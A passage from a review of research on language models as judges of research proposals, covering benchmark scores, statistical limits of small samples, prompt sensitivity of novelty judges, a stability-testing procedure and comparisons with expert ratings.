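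Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrower specialities, because expectations about the facts cause so much disagreement. This might make verdicts better informed, but it may not increase agreement. In Hesselberg and colleagues' study of Norwegian funders, reviewers chosen for their subject knowledge disagreed more than other reviewers did.

### How language models did

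The team tested 19 models. Each model read two proposals and the researchers' scoring instructions, then gave the probability that a particular researcher had scored the first proposal higher. The team averaged these probabilities over both orders of the proposals, and over versions with and without the original question. The model's verdict was the proposal with the higher average probability.

Scores ranged from 41% to 60%. Under the formula for two equally good raters, a judge that was always right would score about 87%, so the experts' 77% isn't a ceiling. The table gives results for six of the models. The scores for different questions come from the version that included the questions.

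| Model | All 92 pairs | Different questions (74 pairs) | Same question, shown (18 pairs) | Same question, hidden (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 58% | 57% | 28% | 50% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 41% | 47% | 22% | 56% |

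When two proposals answered the same question and the model could see that question, 16 of the 19 models did worse than chance. Scores around 30% suggest a shared bias towards the wrong proposal. Researchers and models were told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models did so anyway. According to a classifier, 42% of the models' written justifications for same-question pairs were based on fit to the question, compared with 5% for other pairs.

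Hiding the question raised the average score of all 19 models on these pairs from 33% to 47%. This removes most of the bias, but the models still do no better than guessing. There are only 18 such pairs, and all the models judged the same ones, so a few unusual ones could have affected every score.

Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

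Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' answers. It moved Fable 5's probability by an average of 4 points, and that of Qwen3.7-Max, an Alibaba model, by 25. Part of this is inconsistency unrelated to order, since asking Qwen3.7-Max the same question again in the same order moved its answer by 16 points. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower, even though the team averaged their answers over both orders.

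The models also seem to weigh the criteria differently from the researchers. In a separate test, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' importance ratings correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had little or no positive correlation with the models' own. Some of these models might have matched the researchers more often by simply choosing the proposal they considered more novel.

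Showing models examples of the researchers' past verdicts raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on shallow patterns, such as which techniques a given researcher seemed to like.

### How much 92 pairs can show

A judge that guesses on n independent pairs has an expected score of 50%, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

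For 92 pairs, the standard error of a guessing judge's accuracy is 5.2 percentage points, so about 95% of guessing judges would score between 40% and 60%. That range just about covers the scores of all 19 models.

Fable 5's 60% is 1.9 standard deviations above chance, which would be fairly good evidence that it does better than guessing if it were the only model tested. But if 19 judges guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one scored 60% or more. The 19 scores average 52% with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly the spread that guessing would produce. The models judged the same pairs and may share biases, so this comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to trust the ranking. Another reason for doubt is that the scores changed with the wording of the question. When the team asked for the model's own preference instead of a prediction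 about a particular researcher, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Grok 4.5 fell from 58% to 50%.

The pairs aren't independent either. Four proposals appear ten times each, so a judge's opinion of just four proposals affects 40 of the 92 verdicts. In the most extreme case, the ten verdicts involving each of these proposals would all be right or all be wrong together. Treating the other 52 pairs as independent, the standard deviation would then be

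√(0.25 × (52 + 4 × 10²)) / 92

or about 11.6 points. The true figure lies somewhere between 5.2 and roughly that.

With the 40 pairs dropped, Fable 5 scores 62% on the remaining 52 and the experts' agreement falls to about 70%, so the gap between them shrinks from 17 points to 8. Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, falls from 56% to 40%. The experts still do better than every model, but the benchmark can't measure their lead precisely.

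Fable 5 did best on the 74 pairs from different questions, where it scored 69%. That is 3.3 standard deviations above chance if the pairs are independent. Its score fell to 61% when the questions were hidden. Fable 5 can probably predict these researchers' preferences to some extent, but the 69% is likely an overestimate because it was picked as the best of many scores.

Newer models weren't clearly better than older ones. The seven newest, all released in July 2026, averaged 52%, the same as all 19 models tested.

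A low score on TASTE doesn't mean that a model has poor research judgement in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured a different part of research judgement, using results instead of expert agreement. A model received a fixed research problem and designed a series of experiments, a separate coding system ran them, and the model used each result to plan the next one. On eight AI research tasks, the best human attempt needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model could well be good at designing experiments for a given problem, with feedback along the way, but poor at deciding in advance which problem is worth working on.

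### Whether either side had enough time

The researchers had about six minutes alone with each proposal and four more to discuss it. Si and colleagues' reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, although the proposals they read were three or four times as long. Haste may explain some of the misreadings, and the researchers sometimes judged proposals outside their specialities.

Two smaller trials also suggest that quick verdicts are unreliable. In one, researchers compared proposals of about 500 words, some written by people and some by models, without discussing them or rating their confidence. The reviewers agreed about half the time and showed no overall preference for either the human or the model proposals. Baig and colleagues concluded that the reviewers would have needed more time and a discussion stage.

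In the other trial, the team slipped two proposals from an earlier automated system into a real selection round for the Fellows Program. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written either. The team attributes this partly to the quality of the proposals and partly to the limits of hurried review.

The models also had limited context, since they worked from the proposals and a description of the study and had no partner to point out a misreading. Fable 5 improved with extra reasoning, which suggests that some models could do better with more resources, but most of the others gained little from the extra reasoning.

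The lack of a partner also affects the comparison with people. The 77% figure is for researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague. On the larger set of same-question pairs, researchers working alone agreed with outsiders 53% of the time, or 59% when they were strongly confident. These pairs differ from the ones the models judged, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but an expert working alone might do no better than Fable 5. TASTE therefore shows only that the best model trails researchers who had discussed the proposals, not experts in general.

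### What the filters leave out

Selecting ideas that experts agree on could remove those that are hardest to judge, and perhaps the most original, since experts may be unsure how to rate unfamiliar ideas.

The filters remove close calls. Of the 1,071 overall scores researchers gave, 72% were a 2 or a 3, so the most common hard choice is between a 2 and a 3. A benchmark that requires a two-point gap excludes these choices. A funder choosing among many decent proposals would face them constantly, and neither the experts' 77% nor the models' scores measure how well anyone would make them.

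Keeping the discarded verdicts wouldn't have solved the problem. After discussion, researchers with weak confidence agreed with outsiders on only 46% of same-question comparisons, and those with medium confidence on only 42%. Even an excellent judge would score close to chance against labels like these.

Some debatable labels survived, as the outsiders' majority preferred the other proposal on 16 of the 92 pairs. But these labels explain little of the models' low scores. Even on the 63 pairs where the outsiders backed the label, Fable 5 scored only 64% and Kimi K3 scored 57%.

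The evidence on originality is mixed. Researchers gave a single confidence rating for all three proposals on a question, so filtering by confidence removes whole topics rather than one strange idea on a familiar topic. Proposals that models rate as more novel also tend to do better under the gold labels, so the filtered benchmark doesn't reward conventional ideas.

A more serious loss of originality probably came before any researcher saw a proposal. The automated filtering favoured drafts that resembled the 93 human-written proposals. Baig and colleagues judged that this improved quality but made the proposals less novel compared with the human work. An idea unlike anything already pitched to the programme would have been unlikely to reach the researchers.

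## Setting up an automated judge and testing its stability

The models in the TASTE study gave different answers when the order of the proposals or the wording of the question changed. Anyone who sets up an automated judge has to choose an order and a wording, and make several other choices that can matter as much as the model. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, varied these choices one at a time for judges of novelty.

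### The choices

An automated judge needs a model and a definition of what it is judging. Sternlicht and colleagues' standard prompt tells the model to act as a senior reviewer at a top AI conference. It counts new frameworks, non-trivial combinations and extensions to unexplored problems as novel, but tells the model not to credit a string of common methods. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) uses a less demanding definition for its Idea Novelty Checker, in which an idea is novel if its purpose, mechanism or evaluation differs from that of every paper the system retrieves, or if it combines these in a unique way or applies them to a new domain. The resonance proposal differs a little from the earlier method, so it might meet the second definition but would probably fail the first.

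The judge can score one idea at a time or compare two. Scoring single ideas requires a cut-off, and Sternlicht and colleagues used the standard of a top conference. Comparing pairs avoids this, but the order of the ideas can affect the verdict. The judge should pick the same text when the two swap places. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested this on 1,120 pairs of general answers, and three small models failed to pick the same text in both orders for between 25% and 76% of the pairs.

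Position bias also varies between models. *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries instead of research ideas, showed judges each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders 795 times, picking the second text in all but one case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this 106 times, picking the second text in 68. Randomising the order of each pair stops the bias from favouring particular ideas, but the bias still adds noise. Showing each pair in both orders reveals the bias, because a judge that always picks the second text votes once for each idea.

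Models can also answer the same question differently on separate calls. Sternlicht and colleagues call the judge three times for a single idea and take the majority answer. For a pair, they make six calls, three in each order, and record a three-three split as a tie. With only one call per order, Claude Sonnet 4.5's tie rate on pairs with a machine-written idea rose from 35% to 54%. Extra calls, like extra reviewers, average out random variation but don't remove a bias they share.

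Retrieval can supply an earlier paper that the judge model would otherwise miss, but the verdict then depends on the search. In tests on published work, the search also has to be limited to papers that appeared well before the one being judged. Researchers often post drafts before submitting them, so Sternlicht and colleagues excluded anything from roughly the six months before the conference deadline.

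The last two choices are reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, and the format of the idea. The idea might be written as an abstract or as a short plan that gives only its purpose and mechanism. Abstracts of finished papers report results that an untested idea can't have, so Sternlicht and colleagues had a model remove those results.

### From pairwise verdicts to a ranking

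The Swiss tournament that Si and colleagues used needs few comparisons but gives a coarse ranking. In each round, about half of the proposals with the same score win, so about six of 200 proposals are unbeaten after five rounds and tie for first place. Si and colleagues chose five rounds after ranking 1,200 conference papers with known review scores. The average review score of the ten top-ranked papers was higher than that of the ten lowest-ranked by 0.56 points after one round, 1.73 after five, and 1.30 after six. With only ten papers at each end, the drop after the fifth round may be due to chance.

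The Bradley–Terry model makes better use of each verdict because it takes account of the opponent's strength. It gives each competitor a strength s and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two competitors of equal strength each win half the time, and a competitor whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's has a 73% chance of winning. The fitted strengths are those that make the observed verdicts most probable.

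*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this model to rank 24 idea-writing systems from more than 6,000 comparisons by 105 computer scientists. It counted a tie, or a verdict that both ideas were bad, as half a win for each side. It then converted the strengths to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. A system called AI-Researcher raised the rating of the model DeepSeek V3.2 from about 1,100 to 1,277. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about 73% of the time.

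Two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 57% of the time, yet rankings of the systems based on random halves of the experts had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. Each system took part in roughly 500 comparisons, enough for much of the random disagreement to cancel out, whereas a single proposal in a five-round Swiss tournament gets only five comparisons.

Other tournaments choose opponents differently. *Chain of Ideas* (2024) compares every idea-writing method with every other and judges each pair in both orders. *LigBench* (2026) compares a new idea with related papers that reviewers have already scored, and adjusts the idea's rating after each comparison. The reviewers' scores give the ratings an outside reference point, which comparisons among new ideas lack.

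### A judge that searches the literature

The Idea Novelty Checker works in three stages. In the first, it gathers candidate papers by searching for keywords and likely titles that a language model derives from the idea, and for passages that resemble the idea's full text. It can also add papers related to any that inspired the idea.

In the second stage, the system converts the idea and each paper into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and keeps the 100 papers whose embeddings are closest to the idea's. A language model then ranks these by how well they match the idea's application, purpose, mechanism and evaluation, and keeps the top ten. In the third stage, another model call compares the idea with those ten papers and gives a verdict with reasons, guided by 15 expert-labelled examples.

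The labels come from two of the system's developers. They first used three grades of novelty and sometimes drew on their wider knowledge, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.64. Agreement rose to 0.68 when they used two grades and judged each idea only against the ten papers supplied, but an idea that differs from those papers may already have appeared elsewhere.

As noted earlier, this judge matched expert labels on 26 of 32 ideas (81%). The novelty prompt from Si and colleagues' system matched 25 when given the same papers, a difference too small to show which is more accurate.

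Shahid and colleagues also tested the ranking step on 58 ideas that were not novel. The full system correctly identified 52 of them as not novel. When the model ranked papers by general relevance instead of by matching parts of the idea, the system identified only eight, even though the two lists of ten papers shared about eight on average. The full system's ranking may have found the one paper that mattered in each case, or the final verdict may be very sensitive to small changes in the list. Because the test contained no novel ideas, it doesn't measure how often the system wrongly labels a novel idea as not novel.

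The wording of the prompt also mattered. Two prompts with similar instructions scored 0% and 60% on a validation set of ten ideas, and Shahid and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### A benchmark from peer reviews

To test judges on more ideas, Sternlicht and colleagues took labels from reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted passages in which reviewers affirmed or disputed the novelty of a paper's contribution. A PhD student checked 50 of these passages without seeing the model's classifications and agreed with the model on 47.

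A paper counted as novel if it was accepted, its average rating was in the top tenth of its research area, and most of its reviewers praised its originality while none disputed it. A paper counted as less novel if it was rejected, its average rating was in the bottom tenth, and most of its reviewers disputed its originality while none praised it. This left 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones.

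The team built two sets of 154 pairs, with both items in a pair drawn from the same research area. The human-only set pairs novel papers with less novel ones. The mixed set pairs the same novel papers with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only the name of the research area and an instruction to generate a novel idea. It had one attempt and no access to the literature.

The six automated judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. Their training data ended before the submission deadline, so they could not have memorised the reviews. Both companies have since released stronger models, and the exact scores may not apply to those.

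### The effect of one sentence

One alternative prompt tells the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference judged one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asks which one they judged novel. Another omits the sentence about reviewers and asks only which idea is novel. The table gives the share of pairs each judge got right, with ties counted as wrong.

| Judge | Human-only, standard prompt | Mixed, standard prompt | Mixed, "judged as novel" | Mixed, "is novel" |
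|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 40% | 60% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 63% | 92% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 86% | 100% | 73% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 63% | 79% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 76% | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 78% | 94% | 41% |

Deleting the sentence lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on the mixed set by 52.6 points. On the human-only set, the same change lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 7 points and Opus 4.6's by about 21. A researcher who tested both judges on published papers would have picked GPT-5.4 as the more stable one and then seen its accuracy drop sharply on machine-written ideas.

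GPT-5.4's two accuracies correspond to 144 and 63 correct verdicts out of 154. Any pair that got the same verdict both times was either right both times or wrong both times, so it can't contribute to the difference. At least 81 pairs, or 52.6%, must therefore have received a different verdict. In general, if a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies and d is the share of changed verdicts, then

d ≥ |a₁ − a₂|

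The actual number of changed verdicts was 86, or 55.8%. The inequality holds for any labels, even random ones, because relabelling a pair can change both accuracies but not the verdicts.

A judge can be equally accurate with two prompts and still change many of its verdicts. If it scores 70% with each, it could have changed its verdict on as many as 60% of the pairs, getting 30% newly wrong and another 30% newly right. Sternlicht and colleagues found something similar when they had judges compare ideas from GPT-5.4 with ideas from GPT-5.1, without any labels. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share of pairs it awarded to its own ideas varied by only 1.3 points across four prompts, yet each change of prompt altered at least 13% of its verdicts.

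In other cases, the prompt also changed the overall result. When Sonnet 4.5 compared its own ideas with those of Opus 4.5, it chose Opus's ideas in 38% of pairs under the standard prompt and 67% under the "judged as novel" prompt. A developer could make a new idea-writing system look better or worse just by choosing the prompt.

GPT-5.4's results show that the two prompts are not interchangeable ways to measure novelty, although people who use these judges generally treat such prompts that way. Different answers to the two prompts may not be inconsistent, since a model could rate one idea as more novel and still predict that reviewers would prefer the other.

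The "judged as novel" prompt's top score is also a poor reason to adopt it. No reviewer had seen the machine-written ideas, so the prompt's premise is false for the mixed set. The prompt may have led judges to look for the idea that came from a real conference paper, which would help explain how Opus 4.6 got every pair right. With the same prompt, Opus 4.6 scored only 79% on the human-only set, where both ideas came from real submissions. Rewriting every idea as a short plan removed many differences in style, and Opus 4.6 still scored 96% on the mixed set. However, the rewrites left differences in content that could reveal which idea was machine-written.

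Removing the warnings against trivial combinations from the definition of novelty made all six judges worse on the mixed pairs, perhaps because machine-written ideas often combine familiar methods. When the judges scored ideas one at a time, the same change helped some judges and hurt others. On human-written ideas, it raised GPT-5.4's macro F1 from 67 to 77 and lowered Opus 4.6's from 81 to 74.

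### Retrieval, reasoning and purpose-built judges

More reasoning helped little. Switching from high to low effort cost at most 7 points and sometimes improved the score.

Giving each judge five retrieved abstracts of related work raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the mixed pairs from 63% to 79%, but lowered GPT-5.4's from 78% to 73%. To test whether a better search would help, Sternlicht and colleagues let a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search without limit before judging each idea. It reached a macro F1 of 78, while Opus 4.6 with the standard retrieval scored 11 points higher at a tenth of the cost.

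The team then examined ten ideas that GPT-5.4 had judged correctly on all three calls without retrieval and incorrectly on all three with it. Retrieval led the model to judge some novel ideas as not novel and some that were not novel as novel. One novel paper combined two existing ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 noted that both measures already existed but counted their combination as novel, as a reviewer had. When given a retrieved paper on each measure, it judged the idea not novel, calling it "a direct combination of existing ingredients".

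The opposite happened with a machine-written proposal to represent taste and smell using images, language, sound and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 first called it a broad combination of known components. With retrieval, it judged the proposal novel because none of the five papers covered the whole idea. The retrieval prompt defines novelty relative to the papers provided, which probably led the model to treat five abstracts as if they were the whole literature.

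Some of these apparent errors may be the reviewers' mistakes. In another case, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict after retrieval turned up a close earlier paper. The benchmark counts the new verdict as wrong because the reviewers had praised the work's originality, but reviewers can miss earlier papers, as all three did with the resonance proposal.

Purpose-built judges did worse than simple prompts. Sternlicht and colleagues tested the Idea Novelty Checker and the AI Scientist's novelty check, which searches repeatedly until it reaches a verdict. Their cheapest prompted judge beat both by 8 to 29 points of macro F1, depending on the model and the set. With Opus 4.6 on the human-only set, the prompted judge scored 74 and cost $2.43, compared with 65 and $77.91 for the AI Scientist's check and 56 and $30.11 for the Idea Novelty Checker.

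Four of the six researchers behind this comparison also worked on the Idea Novelty Checker, so they had little reason to make it look bad. It probably did worse partly because it has a lower threshold for novelty. It scored far better on the novel ideas (F1 of 71) than on the others (41), as you would expect from a judge that calls too many ideas novel. The comparison therefore shows that the system is a poor judge of conference-level novelty, but its search may still be useful.

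### How far to trust the labels

Most of the machine-written ideas were not reviewed. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each was less novel than the highly rated paper it was paired with. Si and colleagues' experts found a model's ideas more novel than human ones, but that study compared the model's best ideas with researchers' ordinary ones. Sternlicht and colleagues took the human ideas from top-rated papers and gave the model one attempt at each of its own.

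As a check, a computer science professor spent about five hours judging 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were machine-written. The set included all 21 mixed pairs that Opus 4.6 got wrong under the standard prompt, four pairs it got wrong with ideas from a stronger generator, GPT-5.4, and five pairs it got right. The professor chose the human idea every time and judged none of the machine-written ideas novel.

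The check is stronger than its size suggests because it targeted the doubtful cases. Either Opus 4.6 or the professor agreed with the label on every pair in the mixed set. Still, one person's judgement can't establish that the labels are correct, and the professor may have recognised machine-written ideas by their vagueness. Sternlicht and colleagues' main defence is that wrong labels could affect which prompt looks most accurate, but not how often verdicts changed.

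The labels on human papers have a different weakness. The novel papers were also highly rated and accepted, while the less novel ones were poorly rated and rejected, so a judge could do well by recognising good papers without assessing novelty.

*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) tested RAG-Novelty, a judge that scores a paper after retrieving similar ones. On 200 ICLR papers, its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with reviewers' scores for technical novelty. When Liu and Zhai replaced each paper's retrieval results with those of another paper, the correlation was still 0.68. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared.

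### Tests that need no labels

Liu and Zhai therefore test judges without any novelty labels. They change the earlier work that a judge compares a paper with, and check whether the paper's novelty score moves in the right direction. For example, the score should fall if the earlier work includes a copy of the paper. They ran these tests on up to 100 papers in each of ten areas of AI research. Each area's collection contained about 1,200 to 1,900 papers.

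The table shows how often four systems passed. A score that moved at random would pass about half the time, and a score that doesn't move counts as a failure. The first system, by Yin and colleagues, measures how far a paper's embedding is from its nearest neighbour. NovaScore splits a paper into claims and looks for each one in earlier work.

| Change to the earlier work | Score should | Embedding distance | NovaScore | AI Scientist check | RAG-Novelty |
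|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of the paper | Fall | 100% | 73% | 70% | 28% |
| Add a paraphrase | Fall | 99% | 49% | 73% | 26% |
| Scatter a quarter of its claims among other papers | Fall | 66% | 43% | 50% | 24% |
| Swap in papers from a distant field | Rise | 100% | 46% | 89% | 29% |
| Remove the papers it cites | Rise | 59% | 38% | 64% | 23% |
| Replace the newest earlier papers with later ones | Fall | 42% | 31% | 40% | 17% |

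The embedding measure takes the least compute of the four and is the best at catching copies and paraphrases. It does poorly when the overlap is spread over several papers, because it uses only the nearest one. It is limited on real cases for the same reason. Liu and Zhai found 197 instances in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. Adding that work lowered the embedding measure's score in only 25% of them. In the rest, some other paper was usually already closer.

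RAG-Novelty fails even the exact-copy test, often leaving the score unchanged, because the model receives only the average similarity and date of the retrieved papers. Si and colleagues' tournament also fails, because its judge has to pick which of two papers a conference accepted, and a copy of a good paper looks just as acceptable as the original. Adding a copy of a paper lowered that paper's rank, but so did adding an unrelated one.

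Language models can do better when they compare claims individually. The OpenNovelty system identified every exact copy and at least 96% of paraphrases in the two areas where Liu and Zhai tested it. It also caught 76% to 78% of cases in which they had scattered a paper's claims, and raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered collections. It used about half a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per paper, so it may be practical only for ideas that have passed a filter that uses fewer tokens.

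Liu and Zhai present these tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a judge could pass them all and still judge novelty poorly. The collections are also far smaller than the real literature, and the tests can't remove what a language model has already learned about a paper in training.

### A short stability test

Anyone planning to use an automated judge can combine the two approaches:

1. Collect about 100 pairs of the ideas the judge will actually be scoring, matched by topic. Published papers aren't a good substitute, and labels aren't needed.
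2. Run the judge twice with identical settings, showing every pair in both orders each time. Count a pair as a tie if the two orders disagree. The share of verdicts that change between the runs is the judge's background noise.
3. Write three more prompts that seem equally reasonable, at least one of which doesn't mention reviewers, and run the judge with each.
4. Return to the original prompt, then change the format of the ideas in one run and switch retrieval on or off in another.
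5. For each change, count the pairs whose verdict differs from the first run, and compare this with the background noise. If 20 of the 100 verdicts change, the margin of error is about 8 points either way.
6. If the judge uses retrieval, have it score some ideas singly, with a paraphrase of each idea among the retrieved papers. It should call those ideas not novel. Repeat with an unrelated paper in place of the paraphrase, which should make no difference.

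Steps 2 to 4 take about 1,400 calls. Sternlicht and colleagues paid about $14 for roughly 900 calls to Opus 4.6 at high reasoning effort, so the test should cost a few tens of dollars. Anyone comparing two idea-writing systems should work out the winner separately for each prompt, because a lead that disappears when the prompt's wording changes isn't good evidence that one system's ideas are more novel.

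## Checking an automated judge's novelty and creativity scores against experts

An automated judge can give the same verdict under every prompt and still be wrong, so researchers compare its verdicts with those of experts. The published comparisons conflict. Two 2026 studies found that automated judges are poor at recognising novelty, while two others from that year found fair agreement with people. Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers set up their comparisons.

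### Two studies that found poor agreement

Schopf and Färber built their benchmark, RINoBench, from reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2022 and 2023. Reviewers had scored each paper's technical and empirical novelty, and the benchmark keeps only papers whose scores differed by at most one point. Schopf and Färber converted each paper's average score to a grade from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel) and had a language model rewrite the paper as a short research idea. They then gave seven models 277 of these ideas, along with abstracts of work that each original paper cited, and asked them to grade each idea's novelty and give a reason.

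The best model, GPT-5, reached a macro F1 of only 0.17. None of the seven models correctly identified any of the 15 ideas with the lowest grade. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* repeated the test with newer models, versions of GPT-5.6, and the best macro F1 was slightly higher, at 0.23.

The models' reasons resembled the experts' reasons much more than the models' grades resembled the experts' grades. The models covered 86% to 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 75% to 86% of their points about what was new, and few of the models' claims lacked support. But the models also made many points that the reviewers hadn't. An explanation that lists everything old and new about an idea will include most of the reviewers' arguments, whatever grade it ends with. The grade depends on how much each point counts, which a long list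 may not show.

Sinhahajari and colleagues tested judges on research questions. They selected 746 well-cited computer science papers and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstruct the questions each paper addressed. Other models read the same background papers and wrote five questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in earlier work.

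In 50 cases, two experts also compared the authors' question with the best of five questions from GPT-5.5, without knowing which was which. The table shows which question each expert and each judge considered less obvious.

| | Authors' question | Model's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

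The two experts agreed in 60% of cases. Expert 1 and Gemini agreed in only 22%, and the other three expert-judge pairs agreed in 28% to 40%.

These figures mostly reflect the experts' and judges' opposite overall preferences. If Expert 1 and Gemini had given their verdicts at random, in the proportions shown in the table, they would have agreed 19% of the time. Kappa for this pair is therefore just 0.04, and for the other expert–judge pairs it is between 0.03 and 0.06. Knowing a judge's verdict on a particular case would be almost no help in predicting an expert's. The experts' 60% agreement with each other is also less impressive than it looks, with a kappa of 0.21, because both usually preferred the authors' question and so would often have agreed by chance.

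The scoring rule may have exaggerated the judges' preference for GPT-5.5. It counted a judge as favouring the model if any of the model's five questions outscored the authors' single question. A judge that scored all six at random, without ties, would be counted as favouring the model 83% of the time. The rule can't fully explain the preference, because under the same rule Gemini favoured the questions of a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, only 40% of the time across the full benchmark.

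The experts complained that many of the model's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judges which question was less tied to its sources, the judges chose the authors' question in 82% and 90% of cases. These choices matched Expert 1's verdicts on non-obviousness in 72% and 76% of cases, but Expert 2's in only 46% and 50%. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that the judges had been missing narrowness. The evidence for this is weak, because always choosing the authors' question would have matched both experts more often than the judges did, in 78% of cases for Expert 1 and 56% for Expert 2.

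In a second, more telling test, a revised prompt led Gemini to write broader questions, and the Gemini judge gave them lower scores. The average originality score fell from 2.39 to 1.90, and the average non-obviousness score fell from 1.81 to 1.46. The judge may therefore reward the narrowness that the experts disliked.

### Two studies that found better agreement

In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write long-term research proposals from the titles of US National Science Foundation grants. The original applications aren't public, so GPT-5.1 reconstructed a reference proposal for each grant from its abstract, its reported outcomes and related papers. GPT-5.1 also judged whether the model's proposal or the reference was more original, after seeing the closest published paper to each. SciJudge,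 a model trained to predict citations, judged which would have more impact.

Two experienced researchers compared 33 pairs of proposals. Excluding ties, their verdicts on originality matched GPT-5.1's 72.4% of the time, and their verdicts on impact matched SciJudge's 76.7% of the time. On the 15 pairs that both researchers judged, they agreed with each other 86.7% of the time on originality and 80% on impact.

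Many of the pairs were probably easy to judge. The new proposals came from three systems. Over the full test set, GPT-5.1 preferred the reference to an untrained Qwen3-8B model's proposals 97% of the time and to GPT-4.1's 88% of the time. Only the trained model was competitive, winning 56% of its comparisons. If the researchers also preferred the references to the other two systems' proposals, GPT-5.1 could have agreed with them often without being able to tell which of two good proposals was better. Kargupta and colleagues report one agreement figure for all three systems, so agreement on the hard pairs can't be separated from agreement on the easy ones.

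The judge had also written one side of every pair, and models sometimes favour their own work. If the references really were better, a bias towards them would have been hard to distinguish from good judgement. The sample is small too, with about 60 verdicts from only 33 pairs. Even if all the verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way.

Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, had language models solve biomedical problems by finding analogies in other fields. They scored the solutions with a novelty judge, which they checked on 98 ideas from Si and colleagues' study, half written by people and half by a model. For each idea, the judge retrieved up to 45 papers and kept the ten closest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored the idea's novelty from 1 to 10.

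The judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.41 with the reviewers' average scores, almost the same as the 0.39 that a panel of automated judges reached in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*. Shen and colleagues call the result comparable to agreement between people, citing a correlation of 0.41 between human reviewers. The human figure comes from a different project, which built an automated reviewer of papers, so it doesn't show how much people agree about these 98 ideas.

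Shen and colleagues' other comparison uses the same ideas for both sides. When they counted scores above 5 as "novel", the judge matched the reviewers' average verdict on 63% of ideas, while pairs of individual reviewers matched each other 57% of the time. They point out that comparing the judge with an average may give it an advantage.

The judge did better at comparing methods than at scoring individual ideas. It gave much higher novelty scores to solutions based on analogies than to solutions from a simpler prompt that also asked for ideas from other fields. Four researchers who compared 50 pairs of these solutions also favored the analogy-based ones, choosing them 78% of the time. As with expert ratings, the average score over many ideas can be reliable even when individual scores aren't.

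### Why the results differ

| Study | Sample | Who wrote the ideas | Compared with | Ties | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schopf and Färber | 277 ideas | Researchers | Average of about three reviewers | None | Macro F1 of 0.17 at best | Chosen for close agreement |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | 50 pairs | A model against researchers | Each expert separately | Counted | 22% to 40% | 60% |
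| Kargupta and colleagues | 33 pairs | Models on both sides | Each researcher separately | Left out | 72% | 87% |
| Shen and colleagues | 98 ideas | Half researchers, half a model | Average of an idea's reviewers | None | Correlation of 0.41 | Correlation of 0.41, from another study |

Macro F1 on five grades is a harder measure than a pairwise test. The judge must give the exact grade, so a 3 counts as wrong when the reviewers' grade is 4. In a pairwise test, the judge only has to pick the better proposal.

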